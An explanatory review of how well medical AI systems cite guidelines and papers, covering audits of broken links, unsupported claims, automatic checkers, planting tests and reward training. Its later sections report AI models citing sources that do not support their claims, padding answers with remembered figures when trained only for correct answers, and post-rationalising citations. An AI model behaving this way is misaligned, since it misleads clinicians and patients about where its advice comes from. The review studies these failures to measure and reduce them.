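Jacques and colleagues drew a sample of about 838 citations that oversampled commercial sites, and found that 296 of the links were broken. Adjusting for the oversampling gives an estimate of about 32% for the full set. An address on the Mayo Clinic's website still counts towards the 97.8% even if the page doesn't exist.

This is probably because Claude was writing the addresses from what it learned in training. The researchers used the API with its default settings and don't mention turning on web search.

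The same group had earlier put 100 of these questions to ChatGPT 5.2 Pro through the ordinary chat interface and asked for links. In *Authority Signals in AI Cited Health Sources*, Jacques, Datuowei and colleagues (2026) report that only three of its 618 links failed. Of the remaining 615, 75.7% pointed to established institutions, a category that included Wikipedia (10.7% of all citations), professional associations (8.6%) and journals (5.7%). The rest pointed to commercial health sites and the websites of individual practices.

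A larger share of Claude's citations named established institutions (97.8%, against 75.7% for ChatGPT), but a far larger share of ChatGPT's links opened. The two tests differed in too many ways to compare the models fairly, but they show that a list of respected names can be less useful to a reader than a more mixed list of pages that exist.

In *Health-related AI Overviews turn to YouTube 2–3x more than trusted medical sites*, Deda (2026) analysed 465,823 citations in the AI summaries that Google showed above its results for German health searches in December 2025. Academic research and journals received 0.48% of the citations and government institutions 0.74%, while YouTube received 4.43%. Deda works for SE Ranking, which sells tools for improving visibility in search results. The study's categories don't separate out guidelines either. Still, Mirror can't cite YouTube because YouTube isn't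 in its collection, and the contrast between the two sets of results is so large that the choice of collection must explain much of it.

### How the collection and the definition set the rate

A system's design can determine its guideline citation rate before anyone asks a question. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) describes a system that answers from a small library of clinical guidelines. The model is instructed to use only the sections that the search selects and, if they don't contain an answer, to say that it found no guidance rather than answer from general knowledge. Every citation is therefore to a guideline, so the system's guideline share and its guideline citation rate among answers that cite anything are both 100%. The same is true of ClinicBot, the diabetes chatbot that draws on a single guideline.

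When a guideline citation rate excludes replies that report no guidance, a rate of 100% doesn't show how well the model chooses or reads its sources. Counting those replies would lower the rate, but the rate would then mostly measure how many of the questions the system's library covered.

Mirror's collection also contains journal articles and trials, so its 74.2% guideline citation rate was not guaranteed. The company still decided how many documents of each type to include, and it hasn't published the proportions. With more guidelines and fewer trials in the collection, the same model would probably have cited guidelines more often.

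Licensing can have similar effects. According to *OpenEvidence*, a librarians' review of the platform of the same name, founder Daniel Nadler has said that the platform began with free material from the US government, such as documents from the Food and Drug Administration and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. It later added licensed content from publishers, including the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each new journal adds many research papers that can be cited instead of guidelines, so the platform's guideline share could fall even as its collection improved. OpenEvidence's *Why Was This Source Cited?* explains that its reference lists highlight sources that are highly relevant, from top journals or new, qualities that a ten-year-old guideline from a small society may lack.

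A guideline citation rate also depends on what counts as a guideline. Tan, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence*, collected 6,115 documents as guidelines from health departments, hospitals, medical societies and guideline platforms. They then used GPT-4o to remove consensus statements, position papers and other documents they considered less rigorous, which eliminated more than a fifth of the collection and left 4,792. Mirror's top tier includes at least one consensus statement, so its 74.2% might be lower under this stricter definition.

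A model with a low citation rate may still recognise what the guidelines recommend. Tan and colleagues also tested eight models from 2024 and 2025 on 32,155 recommendations. Each model read a conversation that applied a recommendation, then had to identify the recommendation and name the guideline it came from. The models identified between 71% and 90% of the recommendations but gave the right title for only 4% to 30%. The two measures can also rank models in opposite orders. DeepSeek-R1 identified the most recommendations, at 89.6%, but named 13.2% of the titles, while GPT-5 identified 79.5% and named 29.7%.

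A model that can search for documents rarely needs to remember guideline titles, because each retrieved document comes with its title. Its guideline citation rate could therefore be much higher than the same model's would be without search, even if the advice were the same.

### How the questions set the rate

Even with a fixed collection and definition, the rate depends on what people ask. Suppose a system cites a guideline in 90% of its answers about treatment and 40% of its other answers. Its rate would be 80% on an exam where 80% of the questions concern treatment, but about 57% in a clinic where a third of the questions do.

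The published test sets differ in this way. About 61% of the questions in Mirror's exam involved choosing a treatment, half involved the mechanisms of disease, and many involved both. In the *JAMA* study of OpenEvidence, about a third of real queries concerned treatment. The consumer questions in the Claude audit include "What do flashes mean?", which Claude took to be about the weather. Someone who asks this because they see flashes in their vision mostly needs an explanation and advice on whether to see a doctor quickly. A good patient information page may serve them better than a guideline written for eye surgeons.

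Questions from real doctors are better test material, but how researchers sample them still affects the result. Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, released 620 questions that physicians had put to OpenEvidence during one week in June 2026. Questions about drug treatment and toxicity formed the largest group, followed by evaluation and management, then diagnosis and prognosis. The questions came from an initial sample of 100 for each of 36 specialties, half with patient details and half without. This ensures that small specialties are represented, but the busiest specialties send far more than one query in 36, so a guideline citation rate on this set would not be the rate that OpenEvidence's users see. The sample also leaves out follow-up questions, which may be more specific and less likely to have a guideline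 that answers them.

For some questions no guideline exists. The recommendations that Tan and colleagues collected are unevenly spread across specialties, with 19.4% in paediatrics and 13.5% in internal medicine, but only 1.1% in ophthalmology and 0.3% each in nuclear medicine and plastic surgery. This partly reflects the size of each field and where the team looked. But a plastic surgeon's question is probably less likely to have a matching recommendation than a paediatrician's, so a system that served mainly plastic surgeons would have a lower citation rate even if it cited a guideline whenever one applied.

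Rare diseases are an even clearer case. For their system on nerve and muscle diseases, Ahmed and colleagues built the top tier from GeneReviews, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and two reference databases of genetic and rare diseases, OMIM and Orphanet. Most of this is expert reference material, and only a small part would count as a clinical guideline under a strict definition. The curated sources supplied 101 protected links in the graph, while the rest of the evidence came from about 2,000 research records. A careful answer about one of these diseases may properly cite case series and an expert-written chapter, which would lower the system's guideline citation rate. A designer could raise the rate by attaching a guideline for a more common disease.

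Guidelines also differ between countries. In *Promise or Precaution*, eleven clinicians in six countries, including Kenya, Oman and Uruguay, asked OpenEvidence about ten common conditions and stated where they worked. Searches from the United States aligned better with management guidelines than those from elsewhere (p = 0.02). This result is exploratory, because there were 80 evaluations and the people who ran the searches also evaluated them. But one would expect it, since OpenEvidence's collection began with American sources. Hosseinian and colleagues say Mirror's collection is also centred on the United States. If a doctor in Nairobi receives an American guideline that recommends a drug her hospital can't obtain, the answer still counts towards the guideline citation rate.

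A more informative rate would be the share of questions with a relevant guideline for which the system cited that guideline. To calculate it, someone other than the maker would first note which guideline, if any, addresses each test question. A separate count would show how often the system cited a guideline when none was relevant. Mirror cited a guideline in 89 of 120 answers, which could be close to perfect if only 90 of the questions had a relevant one. If all 120 did, Mirror failed to cite it at least 31 times.

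## Whether cited sources exist and support the statements

An answer counts toward a system's guideline citation rate even if the guideline it cites doesn't exist or contains nothing like the advice beside it. Finding these errors requires opening the sources. A reviewer did this by hand for 60 of Mirror's answers. Lotan and colleagues looked for fabricated references among thousands from OpenEvidence, but didn't test whether the references supported the statements. That test takes much longer. An answer with 10 statements and 33 references allows 330 comparisons, so most large audits now use a language model to make them and have people check a sample of its results.

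### How SourceCheckup works

SourceCheckup is an early program of this kind, which researchers mainly at Stanford University built. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?*, describe the method in a preprint. They started from 1,200 web pages, a third each from the Mayo Clinic, the medical reference work UpToDate and a Reddit forum where people put questions to doctors. The program then takes four steps:

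1. GPT-4 reads a page and writes a question about it. The model under test answers the question and lists its sources.
2. GPT-4 splits the answer into separate statements. A sentence that gives the risk of iron overload for men and for women, for example, becomes two statements.
3. The program downloads each source and records whether the link works.
4. GPT-4 compares every statement with every source. A statement counts as supported if at least one source contains the necessary information.

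This produces three figures: the share of links that work, the share of statements with support, and the share of responses in which every statement has support. The last is strict because a response with ten statements fails if even one is unsupported. The rule for single statements is more lenient. If an answer cites the wrong guideline for a dose of corvaxaban, the dose still counts as supported if another source in the list gives it.

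Three doctors independently judged 284 pairs of statements and sources. GPT-4 agreed with their majority verdict on 88.0% of the pairs, while any two doctors agreed with each other on 85.2% on average. The higher figure doesn't show that GPT-4 is a better judge than a doctor, because a majority verdict is steadier than one doctor's opinion. GPT-4 agreed with individual doctors 81% to 88% of the time, and the doctors agreed with each other 83% to 88% of the time, so GPT-4 did about as well as the doctors. In a second check, doctors reviewed 110 cases that the program had marked as unsupported and confirmed 105.

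The published version, *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), covered 800 questions, about 58,000 pairs of statements and sources, and seven models that are all now long out of date. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of responses contained at least one statement that their sources did not support. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements lacked support, and nearly half of the responses were not fully supported.

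The preprint's breakdown is still useful because it separates whether cited sources exist from whether they support the statements. With web search, 99% of GPT-4's links worked, compared with 69% without it. But even with search, 31% of the statements had no support.

Those failures were concentrated in some of the responses. GPT-4 with search made about six statements per response. If each statement had independently had a 69% chance of support, only about 10% of responses would have been fully supported, but 54% were. One reason is that more than a fifth of the responses listed no sources, so every statement in them failed. If those responses were about as long as the rest, close to 90% of the statements in the other responses had support. Support also varied greatly with the type of question. About 80% of GPT-4's responses to questions from Mayo Clinic pages were fully supported, compared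 with only about 30% of its responses to the more open-ended questions from Reddit.

*Evaluating GPT-4 Responses on Scars or Keloids for Patient Education*, another early test, reported a much better result. Of 3,250 references, 88.2% were real, and 95.8% of the real ones effectively supported the content, so about 84% of all the references were both real and supportive. The two results may not conflict, because scars are a narrow subject with plenty of patient information, and a reference can support the general content of an answer without backing each statement in it.

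### Audits from 2026

In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) audited Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. In mid-September 2026 they submitted 3,611 questions from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of realistic health conversations, and obtained 3,474 usable overviews. They then used HallOumi, a small open model trained to check claims against documents, to compare the overviews' statements with the pages cited for them.

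HallOumi could score 12,175 of the 24,060 statements in the overviews, and it found support for 47.1% of those. One Google overview that failed included advice to a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, which none of the cited pages recommended.

The 47.1% is too low, because HallOumi is stricter than people are. On a sample of 100 statements, human coders found 67 supported and HallOumi found 54. The two disagreed on 19, and in 16 of those the humans saw support that HallOumi missed. HallOumi therefore recognised 51 of the 67 supported statements (76.1%) and wrongly passed 3 of the 33 unsupported ones (9.1%). If s is the true share of supported statements, HallOumi should report

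0.761 × s + 0.091 × (1 − s)

Setting this equal to 0.471 and solving gives s = 0.567, which matches Agnoli and colleagues' corrected estimate of 56.7%. Their 95% confidence interval, 45.3% to 68.6%, is wide despite the thousands of statements, because the correction depends on the 100 that people read.

The corrected figure still leaves out factual statements with no citation, which made up 20.8% of the total. When those are included, only about 40% of the factual statements that could be assessed had a cited page that supported them. A system can raise its support rate by citing sources only for the statements that are easiest to support, so the rate means little unless the auditor also reports how many statements had no citation.

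Some answers cite no sources. Google's overviews gave none for 17.6% of the questions that Agnoli and colleagues classed as high risk, compared with 6.4% of the low-risk ones. *Sources of Truth* (2026), an audit of 1,140 answers about mental health, found no citations in 14.5% of ChatGPT's answers, 7.1% of Google's overviews and 0.3% of answers from Perplexity, an AI search engine. ChatGPT averaged 32 citations per answer in English, but its median was close to 10. A few answers about medication and treatment guidelines raised the average with very long lists, which a doctor would be unlikely to check between appointments.

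*OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) tested agents, models that can run several searches before they answer, on unsettled research questions. The agents had access to ten biomedical databases. The citation audit covered 4,863 citations from three models with public weights. Only 0.7% led to no paper. Of the rest, 15.9% led to the wrong paper, according to a language model acting as judge. The judge found full support for only 37.4%.

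In one case, an agent reported that a COVID-19 vaccine was about 91% effective. The figure was roughly right and the agent named the right trial, but it gave the wrong ID number for the paper in PubMed, the US National Library of Medicine's index of biomedical papers. The number belonged to a study of eye disease. Software could prevent this error by copying the number directly from the search results instead of having the model write it out.

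Jeong also had a judge from a different model family assess the citations, which lowered the estimated share of wrong papers from 15.9% to 10.6%. Medical experts have not yet checked either judge, so the true figure is uncertain. Both estimates are many times the share of citations that did not lead to any source.

Another audit, *Do AI chatbots find what experts would?* (2026), asked chatbots to list the primary studies relevant to a medical question. Entirely fabricated references were rare and came only from Claude, but all the models made errors in the details of real references. Most reference errors from systems that can search now involve papers that exist.

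### Real papers from unrelated fields

A model without a search tool has to produce references from memory. Ahmed and colleagues, who built the HEG-TKG graph of nerve and muscle diseases, tested this on their 36 clinical cases. Four models that were not told to cite sources gave only two PubMed IDs in total, both for papers in unrelated fields. The team then told three models to cite a PubMed ID for every clinical claim.

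Claude Opus 4.6 gave 577 different numbers. Of these, 88 (15.3%) belonged to relevant papers, 455 (78.9%) to real papers in unrelated fields, and 34 (5.9%) to no paper. The relevant share was 11.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 10.4% for DeepSeek-v3. These shares may overstate the models' performance, because a paper counted as relevant if its record contained a suitable keyword, such as the name of a disease, whether or not the paper supported the claim.

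A quick check misses this problem because PubMed numbers run roughly in sequence and tens of millions are in use, so almost any plausible eight-digit number belongs to some paper. If a model gets a digit wrong, the link opens a different paper, whereas a database search for a title with a wrong word may find nothing. About 94% of the numbers from Opus were real, so if a doctor tried three at random, all three would open about 83% of the time.

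Reading the titles would expose most of these errors, but many people would check only that the link works. The error is harder to notice when the wrong paper concerns a similar disease. A busy GP, for example, could easily accept a paper on one rare nerve disease as evidence about another.

In *Med-V1*, Jin, Fang and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern with GPT-5 on 40 medical questions. When they asked for PubMed numbers, every number matched a real paper, but 85.7% of the citations did not support the claims they were cited for. When they asked for ordinary references with authors and titles, many matched nothing in PubMed, but of those that did match, only 45% to 53% failed to support their claims. An audit that checked only whether cited papers exist would therefore have favoured PubMed numbers, the format with the worst support.

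Newer models may reproduce more from their training data, but the test shows that telling a model to cite its sources does not replace giving it access to them.

### The 99% support figure

HEG-TKG takes its PubMed numbers from a database, so this problem should be much smaller. Ahmed and colleagues found that all 203 numbers in its answers belonged to papers in the right field. They also report 99% agreement between 200 claims and their cited papers. GPT-4.1 compared each claim with the cited paper's title and abstract, then labeled the abstract as entailing the claim (stating or implying it), contradicting it, or neutral.

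The 99% is the share of claims that the abstracts did not contradict. GPT-4.1 classified 106 abstracts as entailing their claims, 92 as neutral and 2 as contradicting them. Citation support usually means entailment, and by that measure the result is 53%.

The difference is large because an irrelevant paper almost never contradicts a claim. The eye-disease study in Jeong's example would be neutral about vaccines. Most of the unrelated papers that Opus cited would presumably be neutral too, so a system with mostly irrelevant citations could also score close to 99%.

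For example, a neurologist had noticed two misplaced papers in HEG-TKG's answers, one of them the gold-tagged paper on myasthenia gravis. These two papers appeared seven times in the sample of 200, and GPT-4.1 labelled them neutral each time, so all seven count towards the 99%. The myasthenia paper must also be among the 203 papers in the right field, because it concerns a nerve and muscle disease.

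The breakdown by tier looks even stranger.

| Tier | Claims | Entailed | Neutral | Contradicted | Share entailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 7 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 0% |
| Silver | 77 | 28 | 47 | 2 | 36.4% |
| Bronze | 116 | 78 | 38 | 0 | 67.2% |

Bronze, the lowest tier, has the best support, with 78 of 116 claims entailed, but this does not show that gold claims are the least trustworthy. Five of the seven gold claims cite the same guideline on Duchenne muscular dystrophy, and the other two cite the misplaced myasthenia paper. A guideline's abstract typically describes its scope and the panel's methods, while the recommendations are in the full text. A single study's abstract usually gives its main results. A judge that reads only abstracts will therefore tend to approve citations to studies and leave citations to guidelines unconfirmed.

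The true support rate is therefore probably above 53%, but finding out by how much would require reading the full papers. The sample also included a deliberate mix of tiers and diseases, so its average may differ from the average across all of HEG-TKG's answers. GPT-4.1 judged answers that it had written itself.

### The Provenance Gap

Ahmed and colleagues combine coverage and citation into one measure, the Provenance Gap. A lower score is better. For each case,

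gap = max(coverage − traceability × reliability, 0)

Coverage is the share of expected clinical points that the answer mentions. Traceability is the share of the answer's claims that have a checkable PubMed number. The researchers assigned each system a fixed reliability value: 0.97 for HEG-TKG, 0.80 for a plain model working from memory, and 0.50 for a model given passages from guidelines and papers.

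HEG-TKG's average coverage is 0.717 and its average traceability is 0.372. Putting those averages into the formula gives a gap of 0.717 − 0.372 × 0.97 = 0.356, close to the published 0.366, which is an average over separate cases. The other two systems have a traceability of zero, so their gaps equal their coverage, which is 0.743 for the plain model and 0.688 for the model with passages.

As a result, among systems without PubMed numbers, the one that mentions fewer of the expected points scores better, and a blank answer would get a perfect score. The formula also subtracts a share of the claims made from a share of the points expected, and these are shares of different things. Reporting coverage and citation support separately would be clearer.

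The comparison with the guideline passages has a more serious flaw. All three systems used GPT-4.1 to write their answers. In HEG-TKG, the model received evidence labelled with PubMed numbers and an instruction to keep those labels. In the guideline-passage system, it received ten short passages from overlapping sources, without their PubMed numbers, and a suggestion to write phrases such as "per GeneReviews". That system had no numbers to copy, so it was almost certain to score zero on a measure that counts them.

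Ahmed and colleagues conclude from this that traceability requires graph structure and not just access to documents. The experiment can't show that, because it introduced the graph and the labels together and so can't separate their effects. A fair test would leave out the graph, put the PubMed number beside each passage, and instruct the model to repeat it. Ordinary retrieval systems already number their passages this way, and a version without the graph might well have matched HEG-TKG.

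Ahmed and colleagues also argue that HEG-TKG's answers are 100% verifiable, although only 37% of the claims have a citation number. They reason that the model writes entirely from stored evidence, which a doctor can look up. But under its instructions, the model may, and should, add clinical expertise of its own, so some of the 63% of claims without a number probably come from its memory. For the rest, a doctor might have to search a long list to find the source of one sentence, because the stored evidence for an average case comes from 199 papers.

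### How far to trust an automatic judge

Researchers usually validate an automatic judge by having people label a sample of the same cases and counting how often the labels match. Raw agreement can mislead, because two judges who guess will still agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. In the sample from Agnoli and colleagues, the coders found support for 67% of statements and HallOumi for 54%. Two judges guessing at those rates would agree about 51% of the time. The actual agreement was 81%, so

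kappa = (0.81 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51) = 0.61

By convention this counts as substantial agreement. It still means that HallOumi got about one statement in five wrong, if the coders were right.

A judge that can't see the sources may be useless. Ahmed and colleagues asked three small language models to rate how verifiable each answer was, from 1 to 5, without access to PubMed. HEG-TKG's answers averaged 4.59 and the plain model's averaged 4.34, although the plain model's answers had no traceable references. The judges appear to have rated how well-referenced the text looked. When the team gave them a report on which references were real and relevant, the plain model's average fell to 1.38 while HEG-TKG's was 4.65, but the judges were then largely repeating the report's findings.

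Simpler methods have the opposite problem of rejecting good citations. *Evidotes* (2026) describes a system that adds scientific evidence to people's health posts online. Its developers used software to check whether each quotation appeared in its source, either word for word or in a close paraphrase. The software flagged 20 citations as invalid, but a doctor found that 11 were correct.

The table compares how often people confirmed the warnings from four automatic checkers.

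| Checker | Meaning of a warning | Warnings confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 in SourceCheckup | No source supports the statement | 105 of 110 |
| HallOumi | No cited page supports the statement | 30 of 46 |
| Text matching in Evidotes | The quotation doesn't closely match the source | 9 of 20 |
| Med-V1 | The cited article contradicts the statement | 32 of 100 |

The checkers cannot be ranked by these figures, because each one worked on different material. The rarer the errors, the larger the share of warnings that are false. HallOumi caught 30 of the 33 unsupported statements in its sample and wrongly flagged 16 of the 67 supported ones. At the same error rates, only one warning in six would be correct in material where 5% of statements were unsupported. A checker that works well on a chatbot that makes many unsupported statements could therefore overwhelm reviewers with false alarms when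 used on one that makes few.

People agreed with 51 of HallOumi's 54 approvals, which made its approvals more dependable than its warnings. A hospital could use a checker like this to decide which citations a person should read, though many of those would turn out to be fine.

### Small specialised verifiers

Using one of the largest models to check every citation in every answer would be expensive. Med-V1, the last checker in the table, is an attempt to check them with a model of only three billion parameters, small enough for a hospital to run on its own equipment. Jin and colleagues, most of whom work at the National Library of Medicine, trained it on synthetic examples. They used a language model to generate two claims from each of a million PubMed abstracts, one that the abstract might support and one that it might refute. They then searched for other articles related to each claim,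 and three larger models voted on whether each article supported it. This produced 1.5 million examples, with verdicts from −2 (strong contradiction) to +2 (strong agreement).

The two versions of Med-V1 gave the expected label for about 73% of 14,274 pairs of claims and articles from five existing test sets. The small models they were built on scored about 51%, and much larger models, including GPT-5, scored between 72% and 74%. Specialised training nearly made up for the difference in size on this task.

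Med-V1's score of 73%, which seems low for a safety check, may understate its accuracy. Jin and colleagues reviewed 200 of its apparent mistakes and concluded that about 70% were not real failures, because the claim was badly worded or the model's answer was also defensible. In one case, an article covered two of the four treatments listed in a claim. Med-V1 called this partial support, while the official label was neutral. But the team reviewed only cases where Med-V1 disagreed with the label. Some of the labels it matched may also be wrong, so its true accuracy could be lower than this review suggests.

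Med-V1 has the same weakness with guidelines as the HEG-TKG audit, because its developers trained it on titles and abstracts. It also doesn't assess the quality of a study. If a badly run trial found that corvaxaban prevents strokes, Med-V1 should still mark that claim as supported.

Verifiers can also work inside a product. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* describes a retrieval system that splits its draft answer into single facts, checks each one and links it to the source passage, so doctors can see which passage belongs to which fact. The method helped smaller models more than larger ones. However, if a system rewrites its answers until a verifier approves them, that verifier's approval rate is no longer an independent measure of quality. An auditor would need a different verifier or human reviewers.

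### Errors in the sources' own references

Because Med-V1 is cheap to run, Jin and colleagues could also apply it to 6,152 guideline articles from 2015 to 2025. They extracted about 57,000 statements that each cited a single source, and Med-V1 flagged about 5% of them as contradicted by the cited article. Two annotators reviewed 100 of the flagged statements and confirmed the contradiction in 32. If that proportion held for all the flagged statements, roughly 1.5% of the extracted statements would cite an article that contradicts them. The true share could be higher, since nobody searched for contradictions that Med-V1 had missed.

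More than half of the confirmed errors concerned how well a treatment works. One guideline stated that leg exercises before a knee replacement improved physical function 12 weeks after surgery. The small trial it cited had found no lasting benefit over that period. An AI system could repeat the guideline's statement accurately, cite the right page and pass every check in SourceCheckup.

Fabricated references are also entering the papers that these systems retrieve. *Fabricated citations*, an audit of 97.1 million references in biomedical papers, identified 4,046 that matched nothing in any database. About one paper in 2,828 contained at least one such reference in 2023, compared with one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. If a system cites one of these papers, the cited source is real, and a reader would have to check that paper's own references to find the problem.

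## Whether the cited source shaped the answer

A real guideline can support a statement without having affected the answer, as happens in post-rationalisation. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call a citation faithful if the system retrieved the source, and the source supports the statement and had a causal effect on it. Automated checkers such as HallOumi compare a statement with its source, so they can test support but not causal use. Support is enough for a doctor confirming a dose today, but a hospital needs evidence of causal use to judge whether the system will follow next year's guideline.

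Wallat and colleagues suggest two checks for systems that read the passages first and cite them as they write. If someone changes the relevant information in the cited source, the answer should change, or the model should rely on something else. If someone adds irrelevant material to the other documents, the citation should not change.

### The planting test

The planting test uses irrelevant material. It has four steps:

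1. The model answers a question from five retrieved passages and cites a passage for each statement.
2. The researchers copy a few words of one statement and paste them into a passage that the model did not cite for it. The passage that it did cite stays in place.
3. The model answers the same question again from the altered set of passages.
4. The researchers check whether the model now cites the altered passage for that statement.

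Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test in September 2026. In one case, they asked who plays the Joker in the film *The Dark Knight*. The model answered Heath Ledger and cited a passage from an article about him. They then pasted "Heath Ledger plays the" into a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but now cited the cartoon summary, even though the article was still there and the pasted words don't name the role.

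The original experiment used Command R+, a model that the company Cohere trained to answer from documents. When Wallat and colleagues planted words in a random passage, the model cited it in 12% of cases. The figure rose to 57% for passages that were relevant but uncited, and 55% for passages that the answer had cited for something else. These are raw rates, and some of the citations might have appeared without the planted words. Khan and Bhuyan therefore subtracted a control:

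controlled rate = P(cite when planted) − P(cite in control)

In the control, the model gets the same passages without the planted words. For a relevant passage that the model did not originally cite for a given statement, the control rate is zero by design, because the control repeats the original input and the model always gives the same output for the same input.

The control makes a large difference when the planted words go into a passage that the answer already cites elsewhere. Khan and Bhuyan's model cited such passages somewhere in its new answer 79% to 90% of the time, but this overstates post-rationalisation because they had selected only passages that the model cited before the planting. When they counted only citations for the planted statement, the controlled rate was between 11% and 20%.

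The main results are for relevant but uncited passages. The model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has seven billion parameters.

| Test set | Citations that moved | Controlled rate |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (Wikipedia) | 52 of 371 | 14.0% |
| HAGRID (Wikipedia) | 64 of 433 | 14.8% |
| QAMPARI (Wikipedia) | 29 of 319 | 9.1% |
| RAGTruth (web pages) | 25 of 864 | 2.9% |

Khan and Bhuyan also give a pooled rate of 10.7%, which they call exploratory. The counts in the table add up to 170 of 1,987, or 8.6%, and the plain average of the four rates is 10.2%, so they must have weighted the results some other way.

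The 14.0% on Natural Questions is much lower than the 57% that Wallat and colleagues found with questions from the same set. Their model, Command R+, could cite several passages for one statement, so it could add the altered passage and keep the original. Khan and Bhuyan allowed only one citation per sentence, so a citation to the altered passage had to replace the original one. The two teams also used different models and different rules for choosing the planted words. Wallat and colleagues counted only cases in which the old statement reappeared.

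A moved citation shows that the number next to the sentence is a poor record of where the answer came from, but it doesn't prove that the answer came from memory. The model may have learned Ledger's name from the article and then attached the wrong number. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge another possibility: the altered passage contains words from the statement, so a model that cites it could be following the instruction to cite the passages. They have not checked by hand how often this explanation fits.

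A citation that stays the same also does not prove that the model used the source. A model could produce the answer without using the source, then choose the right passage every time by looking for the best match. The 14.0% therefore does not show that the other 86% of citations were faithful.

Both experiments used general questions, and the controlled one used small models. The rate for web pages was less than a third of the rate for any Wikipedia set, so the rate clearly depends on the material. No one appears to have published a medical version of the test yet. It would be worth doing, because guidelines already contain many repeated phrases like the text planted in the test. "10 mg twice daily" might appear in the chapter on atrial fibrillation, the chapter on blood clots in the leg and last year's edition, and a model that matches wording could cite any of them.

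### How a model decides to cite

Looking inside the model is one way to get past the limits of the planting test. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) did this with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model. They ran each question twice, once with a short document that contained the answer and once with an unrelated document. The model usually opened a citation after its answer in the first case and ended the sentence in the second.

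They then copied internal signals from one run into the other, one location at a time, and measured how far the model's preference for citing shifted:

score = (patched − unrelated) / (relevant − unrelated)

Each term measures how strongly the model prefers opening a citation to ending the sentence. Suppose this preference is 4 with the relevant document and −2 with the unrelated one. If copying one signal from the first run into the second raises the second run's preference to 1, the score is 3/6, so that signal restored half of the citing behaviour.

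No single part of the model controlled citation. Citation began with name matching. When the document contained "Kampala is the capital of Uganda" and the question was about the capital of Uganda, the model marked "Uganda" as a name that appeared in both. With the question worded the same in both runs, changing the signal at that word in the question was enough to restore or break the citation. The signal at the answer itself was not among the most decisive.

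Van Dort and Heuss also found that when they amplified the relevant components by 20%, the model supplied more than 90% of the citations it had previously missed, with a negligible effect on whether its answers were correct. Citing and answering therefore seem to be partly separate processes. The evidence is limited, though, because the researchers did not trace how the model produced its answers. With several documents and harder questions, the same adjustment raised the share of answers that cited exactly the right documents only from 0.1% to 2.4%.

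Name matching would also explain the Joker example, since the planted words added Heath Ledger's name to a passage that already mentioned Batman and the Joker. Name matching would be a weak guide in medicine, because almost every passage a search returns for a question about corvaxaban in atrial fibrillation will name both the drug and the disease, including passages that give the wrong dose.

### Rewarding supported answers

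Developers can also try to train a model to cite sources better. Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026) did this in *MedAgent-R1* with a medical agent built on the same small Qwen model that Khan and Bhuyan tested. The agent searches clinical guidelines, drug information, a medical knowledge graph and PubMed abstracts. It then summarizes the evidence with numbered citations and gives an answer.

After learning from worked examples, the agent averaged 69.6% on four sets of medical exam questions. The researchers then used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries several answers and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. When they rewarded only correct answers, accuracy rose to 74.6%, but the share of claims that had no citation, or whose cited passages did not support them, rose from 16.5% to 31.8%.

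Chen and colleagues call this share the fabrication rate, although the cited passages were real and the agent had retrieved them. GPT-5.5 judged the claims, and two physicians who reviewed 300 of them agreed with it 91% of the time. The rate includes both missing citations, which readers can see on the page, and citations that don't support their claims, which look like any other citation.

In one example, a 62-year-old man has newly diagnosed type 2 diabetes and had a heart attack two years ago. The agent retrieved a guideline and correctly recommended metformin with empagliflozin. It then added, without a citation, that drugs in empagliflozin's class had reduced major cardiovascular events by 38% in a large trial. The trial found a 14% reduction in those events and a 38% reduction in cardiovascular deaths. Because the exam answer was right, the agent received full credit, and training reinforced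 filling in figures from memory.

Chen and colleagues changed the reward so that a correct answer earned credit only if the cited evidence supported every claim. With their weights, the reward is

reward = gate × accuracy + 0.2 × relevance + 0.5 × support − 0.1 × (searches / 8)

Accuracy is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Relevance is the share of searches that returned relevant material. A small language model scores from 0 to 1 how well the cited passages support each claim. If every claim scores above 0.7, the gate is 1 and support is the average score. Otherwise, the gate is 0 and support is −0.5.

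If the agent answers correctly after three relevant searches and its claims have an average support score of 0.92, the reward is 1 + 0.2 + 0.46 − 0.04 = 1.62. If one claim had scored 0.10, the agent would lose the credit for its correct answer and the reward would be about −0.09. A wrong answer with well-supported claims would get 0.62, so this training rewards a supported mistake more than a correct answer with one unsupported claim. The agent can't make up for the bad claim by adding good ones, and the small penalty for searching discourages it from retrieving more passages until one happens to fit.

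With this reward, the share of unsupported or uncited claims fell to 4.7%, and accuracy was 75.1%. Without the gate but with the separate reward for support, the share was 12.8%, so the gate accounted for much of the reduction. A version with 14 billion parameters gave similar results.

Chen and colleagues say that their method can make an agent cite sources that support its answer, but cannot make it use those sources to reach the answer. An agent could decide on metformin and empagliflozin from memory, then search for passages that back its decision and cite them accurately. This post-rationalisation would earn the full reward.

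### Why the training results differ

Khan and Bhuyan reached a different result about training on correct answers alone. They tested three search agents that other teams had built from the Qwen model with rewards based mainly on correct answers. On Natural Questions, planting moved 12.8%, 14.1% and 14.7% of the agents' citations, compared with 14.0% for the original model. No agent improved significantly on any of the four test sets, and one, R-Search, was 3 points worse on RAGTruth. The study could reliably detect only differences of about 7 points or more, so smaller improvements are possible.

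The two studies measure different things. The false claim about empagliflozin adds to the fabrication rate because nothing the agent cited supports it. In the planting test, a supporting passage is normally available throughout, and the researchers check only whether the citation still points to it. Training can make a model add more claims from memory without changing how easily copied words attract its citations.

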